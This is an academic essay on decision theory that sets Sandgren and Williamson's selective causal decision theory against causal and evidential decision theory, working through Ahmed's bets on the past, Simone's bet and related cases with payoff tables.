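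Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent's credences about her own acts don't affect her choice, because she chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) allows that she may infer from her intention that she will act on it. But he leaves this belief out of the model of her decision because it plays no part in forming the intention.

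Rabinowicz replies that a useless credence need not disappear. If the agent had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, she still has it when she starts to deliberate. He also thinks such credences can be useful. She can use them to judge which options deserve little thought, and they explain why the man in Death in Damascus keeps changing his mind. Spohn responds to the last two points that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation. That may be true of his own theory, but Joyce can't give the same reply, because the search for equilibrium in his theory depends on credences about acts.

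Another argument for the strong thesis is based on treating a credence as a betting rate, the price of a fair bet divided by its prize. If an agent pays 90 for a fair bet that returns 200, her credence is 0.45. Suppose she slightly prefers white wine to red, but would order red for a profit of more than 4. She should accept a bet on her choosing red that costs 10 and returns 15, since she can order red and make a profit of 5. She should refuse one that costs 4 and returns 6, because a profit of 2 is too small. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, so no betting rate explains her behaviour.

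Rabinowicz accepts that she has no betting rate for her choice of wine, but denies that she therefore has no credence. The offer of a bet gives her a new reason to order red, and so changes the credence that the bet was supposed to measure. He seems right, because she could have had a credence before the offer even if the offer changed it.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, makes a more ambitious argument. Suppose an agent prefers act a to act b, and someone offers her a bet that she will choose a. She controls both the act and the bet, so she can guarantee a win by accepting the bet and choosing a. She should therefore pay any price up to the full prize. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will choose a. By the weak thesis, b is then no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving nothing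 for the principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent may use credences about her options to calculate expected value. He allows that she could have such credences, but considers them useless for deliberation.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent might be willing to choose option a and bet on it together without being willing to take the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that his agent has full control over the combination, so she has no such doubts.

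In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek raises objections that this answer does not meet. A rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may need time to work out which option is rational. And someone who is certain that she will order red wine is still able to order white. Hájek also thinks it obvious that a diner who is still choosing can consider herself more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

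He does not accept that deliberating agents lack evidence about their choices. They can draw on their past behaviour and, as Joyce argued in 2002, on their own volition, which onlookers cannot observe. Schwarz explains in *A dutch book against CDT?* how such evidence can be harmless. A gambling addict who has often given in to temptation has evidence that she will gamble tonight, but this gives her no reason to gamble.

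Part of the dispute may be verbal. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the strong thesis is true if "credence" has Frank Ramsey's operational meaning, but false under a trivial extension of Ramsey's model. On this account, Joyce's rejection of the thesis depends on how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief", and he agrees with its defenders more than he appears to. Even so, he cannot use the strong thesis to support his reply to Ahmed unless he gives up the credences his own theory requires.

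### What the strong thesis would do to the bet on P

The strong thesis would not rescue CDT from Ahmed's case anyway. If an agent has no credence in her options, she also has none in anything she thinks depends probabilistically on them. Hájek gives the example of a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq who believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had a credence that she will worry, he would have the same credence that he will go to Iraq.

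The same is true of Alice and P. Rabinowicz gives a general formula for recovering a credence in an act from a credence in an event that depends on it. Here it yields

C(Bet 2) = [C(P) − C(P | Bet 1)] / [C(P | Bet 2) − C(P | Bet 1)] = [C(P) − 0] / [1 − 0] = C(P)

So if Alice has no credence that she will take Bet 2, she has no credence in P and therefore cannot calculate the causal expected utility of either bet.

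But Bet 1 still dominates Bet 2, and that comparison needs no credence in P. Hájek describes a choice between nothing and a prize of $1,000,000 that depends on a proposition in which the agent has no credence. She should clearly take the chance of the prize, although its expected utility is undefined. A causal decision theorist who accepts the strong thesis can reason the same way about Alice, and so still has to recommend Bet 1.

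EDT does not need a credence in P either, because it uses only the conditional credences C(P | Bet 1) = 0 and C(P | Bet 2) = 1. Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis does not forbid conditional credences. EDT therefore still values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, so the two theories still disagree.

Levi claims that the strong thesis disposes of Newcomb's problem, but his reason doesn't apply to Alice. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that each choice is very likely given the forecast of it. EDT uses the reverse, the probability of each forecast given the choice. To calculate this, the agent needs an unconditional credence in the forecast, which then fixes a credence in her own choice. Alice doesn't need this calculation because she is certain that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2, and neither does an agent who is certain that the predictor is right.

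Levi's position would do little to support CDT in any case. If Newcomb problems are not proper decisions, defenders of CDT lose their main argument against EDT, and Levi himself considers his thesis incompatible with CDT. Joyce therefore needs a different reason for denying that Alice faces a decision if he is to defend CDT.

### The threat to compatibilism

Sandgren and Williamson object that Sobel's reason would rule out far too many decisions. For an agent convinced of determinism, it is as if an infallible predictor were always in the background. If that prevents her from regarding both boxes as open to her, it also prevents her from regarding both taking and leaving an umbrella as open to her. Compatibilists deny that determinism has this consequence, and it would be odd for them to accept it only to protect a decision theory.

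Joyce's appeal to framing avoids this result, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that Alice could not have done otherwise. If determinism is true, the person who leaves her umbrella at home could not have done otherwise in that sense either. Alice differs in having a stake in a proposition that settles her choice. Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about such a proposition should affect whether she faces a decision. Alice doesn't know which bet the past has determined, so she can treat both as open, just as someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat both options as open.

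A small change to the umbrella case shows how strange Joyce's distinction is. Suppose a friend offers the person a one-cent bet on whether the past and the laws determine that she takes the umbrella. The outcomes now depend partly on a proposition that settles her act, so her states must specify whether it is true, and each state therefore entails a single act. By Joyce's standard, she is no longer making a decision, although she has as much reason as before to stay dry. Joyce could tell her to ignore the cent, but he would then have to explain why she may ignore a small stake of this kind while Alice may not treat a larger one as part of an ordinary decision.

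Compatibilists also don't usually accept the excuse that the universe chose and the person merely discovered the result. Sandgren and Williamson doubt that this excuse becomes acceptable just because money depends on what the universe determined. Kment has a similar doubt, because the past and the laws might determine an act by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to perform it.

### Advice for Barbara and Ian

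The other main complaint is that the reply leaves people without advice when good advice seems available. Sandgren and Williamson agree with Ahmed that decision theory should advise people who believe in determinism, and support this with a second bet on the past. The agent must choose between A1 and A2, and knows that exactly one of three propositions about the past and the laws is true. P determines that she takes A2, while Q and R each determine that she takes A1.

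| | P (determines A2) | Q (determines A1) | R (determines A1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| A2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. Let each have a credence of 0.98 in the favoured proposition and 0.01 in each of the others. The values of their options, rounded to whole numbers, are:

| | Barbara | Ian |
|---|---|---|
| A1 according to CDT | −96 | 195 |
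| A2 according to CDT | 1 | 1 |
| A1 according to EDT | −97 | 197 |
| A2 according to EDT | 100 | 100 |

Both theories recommend A2 to Barbara and A1 to Ian, as do Sandgren and Williamson. But each of the three propositions entails a single act, so on Joyce's view neither person faces a decision. An adviser who accepted this view could only tell them both to do what they will. Barbara and Ian could fairly complain that this advice ignores their disagreement about the world.

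Joyce might answer that Barbara and Ian are too sure of what they will do to be deliberating. Each is at least 98% confident of taking A1, and it is odd to advise Barbara to do something that she thinks the laws almost certainly exclude. But we can easily remove this feature by giving both a credence of 0.5 in P, so that neither expects one act more than the other. Barbara then has a credence of 0.49 in Q and 0.01 in R, and Ian has the reverse. According to CDT, A2 is now worth 50 to each, while A1 is worth −47 to Barbara and 97 to Ian. They still seem to need different advice, because A1 would probably mean a loss for Barbara and a gain for Ian.

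A better answer would be that Barbara should hope to find herself taking A2, since she would then win 100, while Ian should hope to find himself taking A1. This would explain the intuition without treating either of them as making a choice. It would also raise a problem for anyone who advises Barbara on causal grounds. CDT favours A2 for her mainly because it would avoid the loss of 100 if Q is true, but Q rules out A2. If the adviser ignores the combination of A2 and Q, the only remaining reason to favour A2 is the prize of 100 when P is true, and Barbara cannot make P true. The advice then begins to look like a recommendation to seek good news.

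This is a serious challenge to a causal theory, but it does not show that Barbara has no decision to make. Hope is appropriate when a result doesn't depend on one's own thinking, but what Barbara does may well depend on hers. If she works out that she would probably lose 100 by taking A1, and takes A2 for that reason, her reasoning is part of how the past brought about her act, whereas an onlooker could only wait to see what happened. Joyce's description of her as merely finding out what she will do leaves out this difference.

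Joyce could also accept that decision theory has no advice for Barbara and Ian. That position is consistent and would suit someone who already believed that determinism leaves no room for choice, but it is much less attractive to a compatibilist. It also doesn't help when each state rules out only one of three acts, since the agent then has a choice even by Joyce's standard. Sandgren and Williamson agree with Joyce that the framing of a problem matters. But they think that when a state settles the choice, the agent still has a decision to make and should disregard some of the outcomes in her table.

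## Simone's bet and selective causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson introduce their theory with a case that is easier to judge than Alice's. Simone is convinced that the laws of nature are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on H, a proposition about the past to which she assigns a credence of 0.99. If she accepts, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not accept.

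| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10,000 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

She cannot influence H, so CDT uses her plain credence in it:

U(accept) = 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.9

U(refuse) = 0

CDT therefore recommends that Simone accept, but she can never win the car. If H is true, the past and the laws lead her to refuse, and if she accepts, H is false and she loses $10.

This case is harder for a causal decision theorist to defend than Alice's. Bet 1 pays Alice more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so she can say that Bet 2 would have cost her more. Simone has no such defence, because accepting is worse than refusing if H is false. Once she has accepted, she knows that H is false and that refusing would have saved her $10. Her bet is like the psychopath button, which also looks attractive only while the agent doubts that she will press it.

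Joyce's requirement that deliberation reach equilibrium helps even less here than it did with the button. Accepting looks better than refusing until Simone's credence in H drops to 1/1001, where the two acts tie. H is true only if she refuses, and is at least 99% likely if she does, so her credence can be that low only if she is about 99.9% confident that she will accept. Joyce would then let her choose either act, and Harper would have her accept with some positive chance. Sandgren and Williamson reply that both answers are wrong, because she should not accept at all.

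### True but irrelevant counterfactuals

Simone's reason for accepting is the counterfactual "If I accepted, I would win a car", and Sandgren and Williamson do not dispute that it is probably true. If H is true, then on Lewis's account the nearest world where she accepts has the same past as ours, so H is true there too and she wins. But they deny that the counterfactual gives her a reason to accept. The fact that an act would bring about an outcome matters to an agent because it makes the act a means to that outcome. If facts beyond her influence guarantee that she will not both perform the act and get the outcome, performing the act for the sake of the outcome is futile. The counterfactual, though true, then gives her no reason for or against the act.

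Sandgren and Williamson still agree with the many compatibilists who would say that Simone is able to accept the bet, for instance because she would accept it if she chose to. They also allow that such abilities may matter to moral responsibility. But they hold that someone can be able to do something that would involve a break in the laws without having a reason to do it for a prize that only such a break could deliver.

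Under determinism, every outcome of every act the agent does not perform would break the laws, so the argument would rule out too much if it applied to all such outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson therefore exclude an act-state pair only when the agent knows that it would break the laws, and in an ordinary bet on roulette she does not know this. They begin with agents who are certain that a pair would break the laws, and consider less certain agents separately.

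They concede that if the die-hard causalists are right and Simone should accept, CDT is already the correct theory for compatibilists. They resist the die-hard position mainly because it is counterintuitive. Philosophers test a theory partly by how well it fits their considered judgements about cases, and few people would judge that Simone should accept. The judgement that she should refuse is better evidence than the corresponding judgement about Alice, because it does not conflict with causal dominance. A two-boxer can agree that Simone should refuse without giving up any principle that supports two-boxing.

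### The three steps

Selective causal decision theory (SDT) turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Identify the act-state pairs that do not deserve weight in deliberation. A pair qualifies if the agent knows that performing the act in that state would break the laws.
2. For each act A, let D_A be the proposition that one of the states excluded for A is true. Condition the agent's credences on the falsity of D_A. The result is her renormalised credence for A.
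3. Calculate the causal expected utility of each act with its own renormalised credences, and choose an act for which this value is highest.

In symbols, the value of A is

U_R(A) = Σ C(K | not-D_A) × u(A, K)

where K again ranges over the dependency hypotheses. An act is permissible only if the first step leaves it at least one state. Without this condition, an act that the laws rule out in every state would have no value at all, since there would be nothing left to average.

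When Simone evaluates accepting, she excludes the state in which H is true, because H and the laws rule out her accepting. Her renormalised credence that H is false is then 1, so accepting is worth −10. When she evaluates refusing, she excludes nothing, and refusing is worth 0. So under SDT she should refuse. Her confidence in H no longer affects the value of accepting.

Alice has to exclude one state for each bet. P rules out Bet 1, and its falsity rules out Bet 2, so

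U_R(Bet 1) = 1 × (−1) = −1

U_R(Bet 2) = 1 × 1 = 1

and she should take Bet 2. Kment derives the same two values. Sandgren and Williamson use slightly different payoffs, with a prize of $2 for Bet 2 when P is true. Their description of the case also has Bet 1 costing $1 when P is false, whereas their table and calculation treat this outcome as a gain of $1. The discrepancy does not affect the recommendation, because Bet 2 is worth 2 and Bet 1 is worth either −1 or 1.

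Lewis's formula cannot reproduce this result, because it ignores an outcome only if the agent has zero credence in the state, and then it ignores that state's outcomes for every option. Alice needs to ignore P when she evaluates Bet 1 but not when she evaluates Bet 2. SDT lets her do this, and it reduces to Lewis's formula whenever no pair is excluded. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who sometimes errs, any of the four cells might be actual, so SDT recommends two-boxing for the usual reason.

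Excluding pairs also avoids a problem with their utilities. Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that if a choice may be predetermined, the agent has to consider inconsistent act-state pairs, to which she cannot assign sensible utilities. Expected utilities that depend on these pairs are undefined in CDT, which gives the pairs some weight, but SDT avoids the problem by giving them none. This advantage matters less to someone who accepts Lewis's small miracles, since winning $10 with Bet 1 is then a coherent outcome in a world where our laws fail.

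### Why each act needs its own credences

The second step may look like a technicality, since deleting the forbidden outcomes and keeping the agent's plain credences would give the right advice to both Simone and Alice. Bet 1 would have a negative value and Bet 2 a positive one. But this method has a serious defect. Suppose Alice will also receive $20 whichever bet she takes, which should not affect her choice. Bet 1 now leaves her with $19 if P is false, and Bet 2 leaves her with $21 if P is true. If her credence in P is 0.1, the values without renormalisation would be

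Bet 1: 0.9 × 19 = 17.1

Bet 2: 0.1 × 21 = 2.1

and the gift would have reversed the recommendation. The problem is that deleting an outcome without adjusting the other weights treats it as an outcome with a utility of zero, and the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Renormalisation makes the weights for each act add up to 1, so the bets are worth 19 and 21 and Alice still takes Bet 2.

The agent also has to renormalise separately for each act. If Alice instead conditioned once on the falsity of every state excluded for at least one act, she would have to suppose that P was neither true nor false.

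The drawback of SDT is that it does not always respect causal dominance. Bet 1 does better than Bet 2 in both columns, but SDT ranks Bet 1 lower because it evaluates the two bets with different credences. Dominance still settles the choice whenever SDT excludes the same states for both acts, as it does in ordinary Newcomb problems. A causal decision theorist who regards dominance as basic will find this restriction hard to accept, but one who thinks dominance follows from caring about what acts achieve can say that it fails where its comparison relies on outcomes that no act can lawfully achieve.

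### When determinism is in doubt

Simone and Alice are certain of determinism. In a case called Uncertain of Determinism, Sandgren and Williamson describe an agent who is not. She must choose between two acts, A1 and A2, and exactly one of three propositions is true. P determines that she takes A2, Q determines that she takes A1, and R leaves both acts open.

| | P (determines A2) | Q (determines A1) | R (determines neither) |
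|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A2 | 2 | −10 | −10 |

A1 does better in every column, so CDT recommends it whatever she believes. SDT excludes P when she evaluates A1, and Q when she evaluates A2:

U_R(A1) = C(Q | not-P) × 1 + C(R | not-P) × 10

U_R(A2) = C(P | not-Q) × 2 + C(R | not-Q) × (−10)

The recommendation now depends on her credences, as two agents with different views illustrate:

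| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in P, Q and R | 0.5, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.98, 0.001, 0.019 |
| Renormalised credences for A1 | Q 0.998, R 0.002 | Q 0.05, R 0.95 |
| Renormalised credences for A2 | P 0.998, R 0.002 | P 0.981, R 0.019 |
| Value of A1 | 1.02 | 9.55 |
| Value of A2 | 1.98 | 1.77 |

SDT tells the first agent to take A2 and the second to take A1, even though the second is much more confident of P, which rules out A1. The value of A1 depends on how an agent's credence divides between Q and R once she excludes P. The second agent has only 0.02 left, but nearly all of it belongs to R, where A1 pays 10. The first has about 0.5 left, and nearly all of it belongs to Q, where A1 pays 1. A2 has nearly the same value for both agents, because both think P far more likely than R.

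Sandgren and Williamson comment that if C(P | not-Q) is close to 1, it is misguided to recommend A1 in an attempt to bring about the impossible combination of A1 and P. This is true, but it doesn't follow that A2 is the better act. For the second agent, C(P | not-Q) is about 0.98, and SDT still recommends A1 because the laws allow her to win the prize of 10 in R. CDT also recommends A1 to her and values it at 9.99, but 9.8 of that comes from the impossible win in P.

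The two agents might also be the same person at different stages of deliberation. Suppose the first agent thinks that if R is true, she is equally likely to take either act. SDT recommends A2, so she becomes more confident that she will take it. Her credence in Q shrinks, because Q would lead her to take A1, but her small credence in R barely changes. When she is 99.9% confident of taking A2, Q and R are about equally likely. A1 is then worth about 5.5 and A2 only 1.99, so SDT now recommends A1.

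If she deliberated as Joyce requires, she would stop at about 99.2% confidence in A2, with the two acts tied. SDT can therefore be unstable in the same way as CDT. Simone and Alice avoid this instability because the exclusions leave only one state for each risky act, so changes in their self-predictions cannot affect that state's weight. The instability arises when an act keeps two or more states and the agent's expectations about her choice affect how likely each of them is. SDT also does not help with the psychopath button itself, since being a psychopath is compatible with both pressing and refraining.

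### When a state rules out one act of three

In Partial Determination, each state rules out one of three acts and leaves the other two open.

| | P (rules out A1) | Q (rules out A2) | R (rules out A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A1's only attractive outcome is the prize of 100 in P, the one state in which the agent cannot lawfully choose A1. After the exclusions, A1 yields 0 in both remaining states, while A2 and A3 each yield 10 in both. SDT therefore values A1 at 0 and the other two acts at 10 each, and permits either A2 or A3. These values are the same for any agent who gives all three states some credence.

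CDT gives different advice. If the agent thinks the three states equally likely, A1 is worth about 33.3 and each of the other acts about 6.7. Sandgren and Williamson apply Joyce's procedure, assuming that each act would leave the two states compatible with it equally likely. At equilibrium, the agent's credence is 1/19 in P and 9/19 in each of the other states. Every act is then worth 100/19, or about 5.3, and she is about 89% confident that she will take A1, which is sure to pay nothing. On Joyce's view she may take A1, and on Harper's she should randomise in favour of it.

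This is perhaps the clearest case for excluding individual pairs, since the agent has a decision to make even by Joyce's standard. A critic might answer that she faces a choice between A2 and A3 if P is true, between A1 and A3 if Q is true, and so on, but she doesn't know which of these choices she faces, so this doesn't tell her what to do. The case again shows why renormalisation is necessary. Without it, A2 and A3 would be worth less than 10, and whichever seemed more likely to be lawful would have the higher value, although the agent knows that she will get exactly 10 from either.

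### The charge of disguised evidential reasoning

SDT and EDT give the same verdicts on Simone, Alice and Partial Determination. Alice excludes the combination of Bet 1 and P, and her taking Bet 1 would also be conclusive evidence that P is false. A critic may therefore suspect that SDT excludes pairs because of what the act is evidence for, and so relies on evidential considerations it is supposed to ignore. This would support Ahmed's claim in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that removing the two cells amounts to rejecting the causal theory.

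Sandgren and Williamson reply that the exclusion rests on the agent's unconditional beliefs about what the laws allow, not on her conditional credence in a state given an act. She holds these beliefs fixed when she deliberates, just as she would not plan around the possibility of outrunning light. Taking Bet 1 would be bad news, but she ignores the $10 prize because the laws rule out her winning it.

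Excluding a pair because it breaks the laws is different from excluding it on evidential grounds, though the difference is hard to see in these cases. Anyone who is certain that the laws hold and that they rule out A and K occurring together also has a credence of 0 in K given A. But an agent can have that credence without thinking that the laws rule out the pair. Suppose she is certain that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has not made a mistake this time, but thinks that the laws would have allowed one. Her credence that the million is there, given that she takes both boxes, is 0. A theory that excluded pairs on evidential grounds would exclude this one, but SDT would keep it and recommend two-boxing if it excludes only pairs that break the laws.

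When the agent evaluates an act A, each theory multiplies her credence in K by a factor, then adjusts the resulting weights so that they add up to 1.

| Theory | Factor applied to C(K) when evaluating A |
|---|---|
| CDT | 1 in every state |
| SDT | 0 if K and the laws rule A out, otherwise 1 |
| EDT | C(A \| K), her credence that she does A given K |

SDT and EDT use the same weights to evaluate an act if the agent thinks she is equally likely to perform it in every state that remains. This condition holds whenever each state determines her choice, because she is then certain to perform the act in every state that does not rule it out. Alice, Barbara and Ian all face states of this kind, so SDT and EDT give exactly the same values in their cases. If the probability of each act is the same in every state, no state is excluded and all three theories agree.

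The two theories can disagree when some state leaves the choice open. The second agent in Uncertain of Determinism has credences of 0.98 in P, 0.001 in Q and 0.019 in R. Suppose that if R is true, she has only one chance in a thousand of taking A1. Out of a million people in her position, about 1,000 would take A1 because Q determined it, and only 19 would take it freely under R. Taking A1 is therefore strong evidence for Q, in which A1 yields only 1, and EDT takes this evidence into account while SDT does not.

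| | CDT | SDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9.99 | 9.55 | 1.17 |
| A2 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Like CDT, SDT recommends A1 here, although people who take A1 do worse on average than people who take A2. The two-boxer's reasoning applies again. The agent cannot influence whether Q or R is true, and both are compatible with A1, so she should not avoid A1 merely because it indicates Q. This advice shows that SDT is not an evidential theory in disguise. A critic may still find it odd that the agent must consider that A1 rules out P but ignore how strongly it favours Q over R. The distinction is principled, since only the first fact limits what A1 can achieve, but it requires SDT to draw a sharp line between impossible combinations and very unlikely ones.

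The charge has more force when every state settles the choice. Barbara's case already raised the worry that SDT in effect tells her to seek good news. SDT recommends A2 for the prize in P, which she cannot make true, and values A2 at the full 100 although her credence in P is only 0.01.

Sandgren and Williamson's defence explains why Barbara may ignore the combination of A2 with Q, but it does not by itself explain why the weight of P should then rise from 0.01 to 1. A formal reason is that the weights must add up to 1. In causal terms, SDT evaluates A2 by what it would bring about in the circumstances in which it can lawfully occur. But these circumstances differ from those in which A1 can occur, and Barbara controls neither. So when every state settles the choice, SDT compares the acts across different possible pasts, as EDT does, and remains causal only in its reasons for doing so and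 in its treatment of other cases.

Agreement with EDT in a limited class of cases is not in itself an embarrassment. McNamara's contextual version of CDT also coincides with EDT in some contexts, including Alice's, and he presents this as an interesting connection between the theories. The more damaging possibility is that the agreement might spread until SDT recommended one-boxing in every Newcomb problem. According to Sandgren and Williamson, Ahmed has given an argument that would have this result. He treats an ordinary Newcomb problem as a lottery in which the agent faces a predictor who is certainly right or one who is certainly wrong. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the table becomes:

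| | Predictor certainly right (0.99) | Predictor certainly wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each column already excludes the outcomes that it makes impossible, and the expected values are the EDT values, 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. If SDT had to use this table, it would recommend one-boxing.

Sandgren and Williamson answer, correctly, that the columns are not dependency hypotheses, so SDT cannot use them. An agent who knows that the predictor is right still does not know whether the million is in the box, and so does not know what either act would bring about. If she divides the possibilities by the contents of the box, all four combinations of act and contents are lawful, and she excludes none. This answer protects two-boxing in ordinary Newcomb problems, but it leaves open what SDT recommends when the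 past has settled both the agent's choice and the contents of the box. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon grants that SDT escapes Ahmed's counterexamples and respects compatibilism, but doubts that it can endorse two-boxing in every version of the problem.

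## Predictions that are less than certain, or that do not rest on laws

Simone and Alice are certain which outcomes would break the laws of nature. Hardly anyone is that certain of a scientific theory, let alone of what it implies about how her own hand will move. A theory that excludes act-state pairs therefore needs a rule for agents who are merely confident, and another for agents whose evidence about their choices comes from a predictor or an oracle instead of laws.

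### Three tests for exclusion

Sandgren and Williamson raise the problem of less than full confidence with a case called Betting on the Past 3. The agent faces the same two bets as Alice, but she is only 0.99 confident that P determines that she takes Bet 2, and 0.99 confident that the falsity of P determines that she takes Bet 1. She might slightly doubt a deterministic theory, or be sure of laws that are deterministic except for an occasional chance event. P has to be a plain description of the past here, because Ahmed's P is false whenever Alice takes Bet 1, even if she doubts determinism.

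For a worked example, let the agent's credence in P be 0.5, and let her doubt concern a single deterministic theory whose truth is independent of P. If the theory is false, she thinks she is equally likely to take either bet. Her credence that she will take Bet 1 and win $10 is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0025. Sandgren and Williamson describe three tests for excluding a pair and do not choose between them. With Ahmed's payoffs, the values in SDT are:

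| Test for excluding a pair | Bet 1 | Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She is certain that it would break the laws | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Her credence that it would break the laws is above 0.95 | −1 | 1 |
| She knows that it would break the laws | −1 if she knows, 4.5 if not | 1 if she knows, −4.5 if not |

The certainty test excludes nothing here, so SDT recommends Bet 1, as CDT does. This is easy to defend on causal grounds, because winning $10 is unlikely but may well be lawful, and causal decision theorists already give weight to unlikely combinations, such as taking both boxes when the predictor forecast one-boxing. The drawback is that the test applies to almost nobody. It may even need to be stricter, because an agent can assign credence 0 to something possible, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. Sandgren and Williamson suggest that the agent might have to rule out every world in which the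 outcome occurs lawfully, however improbable.

The threshold test gives the popular answer, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary, because a credence of 0.95 does not seem much more significant than one of 0.9499. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the threshold may be vague, like the thresholds for "tall" and "bald", and that what some agents ought to do may be indeterminate.

The test also ignores a small chance however much depends on it, and vagueness does not help with this. Suppose Bet 1 pays $1,000,000 if P is true. The agent's credence in P given that she takes Bet 1 is 0.005, so EDT values the bet at about $5,000, while CDT values it at about $500,000. The threshold test leaves the prize out of the calculation and recommends Bet 2 for the sake of a dollar, which neither theory would do.

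The knowledge test can avoid this result. It extends Brian Weatherson's proposal that an agent may leave a state out of her decision table if and only if she knows it does not obtain. Sandgren and Williamson note that knowledge may depend on the stakes. An agent who knows that she cannot lawfully win $10 might not count as knowing it when $1,000,000 is at stake.

But knowledge also requires truth. Two agents can have the same evidence, credences and payoffs, even though the deterministic theory is true in the first agent's world and false in the second's. Only the first can know that winning with Bet 1 would break the laws. The test can therefore recommend Bet 2 to the first and Bet 1 to the second, although neither can tell which agent she is.

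### A small drop in certainty

Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to theories that treat a predictor who is certainly right differently from one who is almost certainly right. He thought that such a small difference in confidence could not affect what the agent ought to do. SDT does not exclude pairs because of a predictor's accuracy, but a similar objection applies to its certainty test. When the agent is certain that P and its falsity each settle her choice, the SDT value of Bet 2 is 2 higher than that of Bet 1. If her confidence falls to 0.999999, the SDT value of Bet 1 is 9 higher than that of Bet 2. The EDT values hardly change. Even at 0.99 they are −0.945 for Bet 1 and 0.945 for Bet 2, compared with −1 and 1 at certainty.

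Sandgren and Williamson answer that a tiny drop in credence can mark the point where something impossible becomes possible. An agent who is certain has no lawful way to win $10, but with a credence of 0.999999 she may have one, so trying to win is no longer futile.

This explains why some change occurs at that point, but not why the change is so large. In the worked example, the agent's credence that she will take Bet 1 and win is only 0.0025, yet once the win counts as possible, its weight in the value of Bet 1 rises from 0 to 0.5. Two-boxers can hardly object to a weight of 0.5, because they also give a large weight to an outcome they rarely get. But they might still wonder why an outcome that almost never happens should get that much weight if one that never happens should get none.

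A finer set of states would remove the jump. Divide P into two states, one in which the deterministic theory is true and one in which it is false, and divide the falsity of P in the same way. The agent is certain that taking Bet 1 would break the laws if P and the theory are both true, so she excludes that pair, but she keeps Bet 1 with P true and the theory false. She treats Bet 2 similarly. The values are

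Bet 1: (0.005 × 10 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.505 ≈ −0.89

Bet 2: (0.5 × 1 − 0.005 × 10) / 0.505 ≈ 0.89

and they approach −1 and 1 smoothly as her doubt disappears. If Bet 1 pays $1,000,000, the same method values it at about $9,900 and recommends it.

SDT as Sandgren and Williamson define it does not allow this division. Their dependency hypotheses distinguish states only by what the acts would bring about, and whether the theory is true makes no difference to what either bet pays. But suppose someone promises the agent one cent if the theory is false, whichever bet she takes. The four states now differ in their outcomes, so they count as separate dependency hypotheses, and SDT with the certainty test switches from Bet 1 to Bet 2. A payment that does not depend on her choice should not have this effect. A defender of SDT would do better to allow the finer states in every case, and would then have much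 less need to appeal to a threshold or to knowledge.

### Ahmed's chancy bet

Finer states do not help if the laws leave every choice to chance. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a bet on Q, a proposition about the distant past. The laws are chancy and make Q 20% likely given that the agent takes A1 and 80% likely given that she takes A2.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
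| A1 | $3 | −$1 |
| A2 | $1 | −$3 |

She cannot influence Q, and A1 pays $2 more whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends A1. The average results favour A2:

A1: 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

A2: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

Ahmed shows that such a case exists whenever taking A1 makes Q less likely than not. Suppose Q has probability n given A1 and 1 − n given A2, and x replaces the 3s in the table. CDT recommends A1 if x is greater than 1, and people who take A1 lose on average if x is less than (1 − n)/n. Both conditions hold for any x between 1 and 4 when n is 0.2, and for any x between 1 and about 1.04 when n is 0.49.

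Ahmed uses this bet against causal decision theorists who say that Alice faces no real decision. In the bet, neither the truth nor the falsity of Q determines what the agent does, so she has a choice even by Joyce's standard. If a causal decision theorist still refuses to apply CDT to this agent, any evidence that our world has such laws is evidence that CDT does not apply to us.

The bet is also a difficulty for SDT. The agent knows that all four combinations are lawful, so none of the three tests excludes anything, and SDT recommends A1. Sandgren and Williamson mention a similar case, in which P fixes the chance of an act at 0.99, but leave it for future work.

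The jump that troubled Seidenfeld also occurs here. Suppose n falls from 0.2 to 0.001, so that 999 out of 1,000 people who take A1 lose a dollar. SDT still values A1 at $2 more than A2. But if n falls to 0 because the laws forbid the winning combination, SDT values A2 at $2 more than A1. Dividing the states cannot make this change gradual, because nothing before the choice settles the outcome.

Whether this shows that SDT has misdiagnosed Alice's mistake depends on what was wrong with Bet 1. Ahmed thinks A1 is irrational for the same reason as Bet 1, because both are bets at bad odds on something the laws make unlikely or impossible. If he is right, SDT corrects only the most extreme case of a general mistake. Sandgren and Williamson think the mistake is pursuing a prize that the laws make unattainable. A1 does not involve that mistake, because one in five people who take it wins $3.

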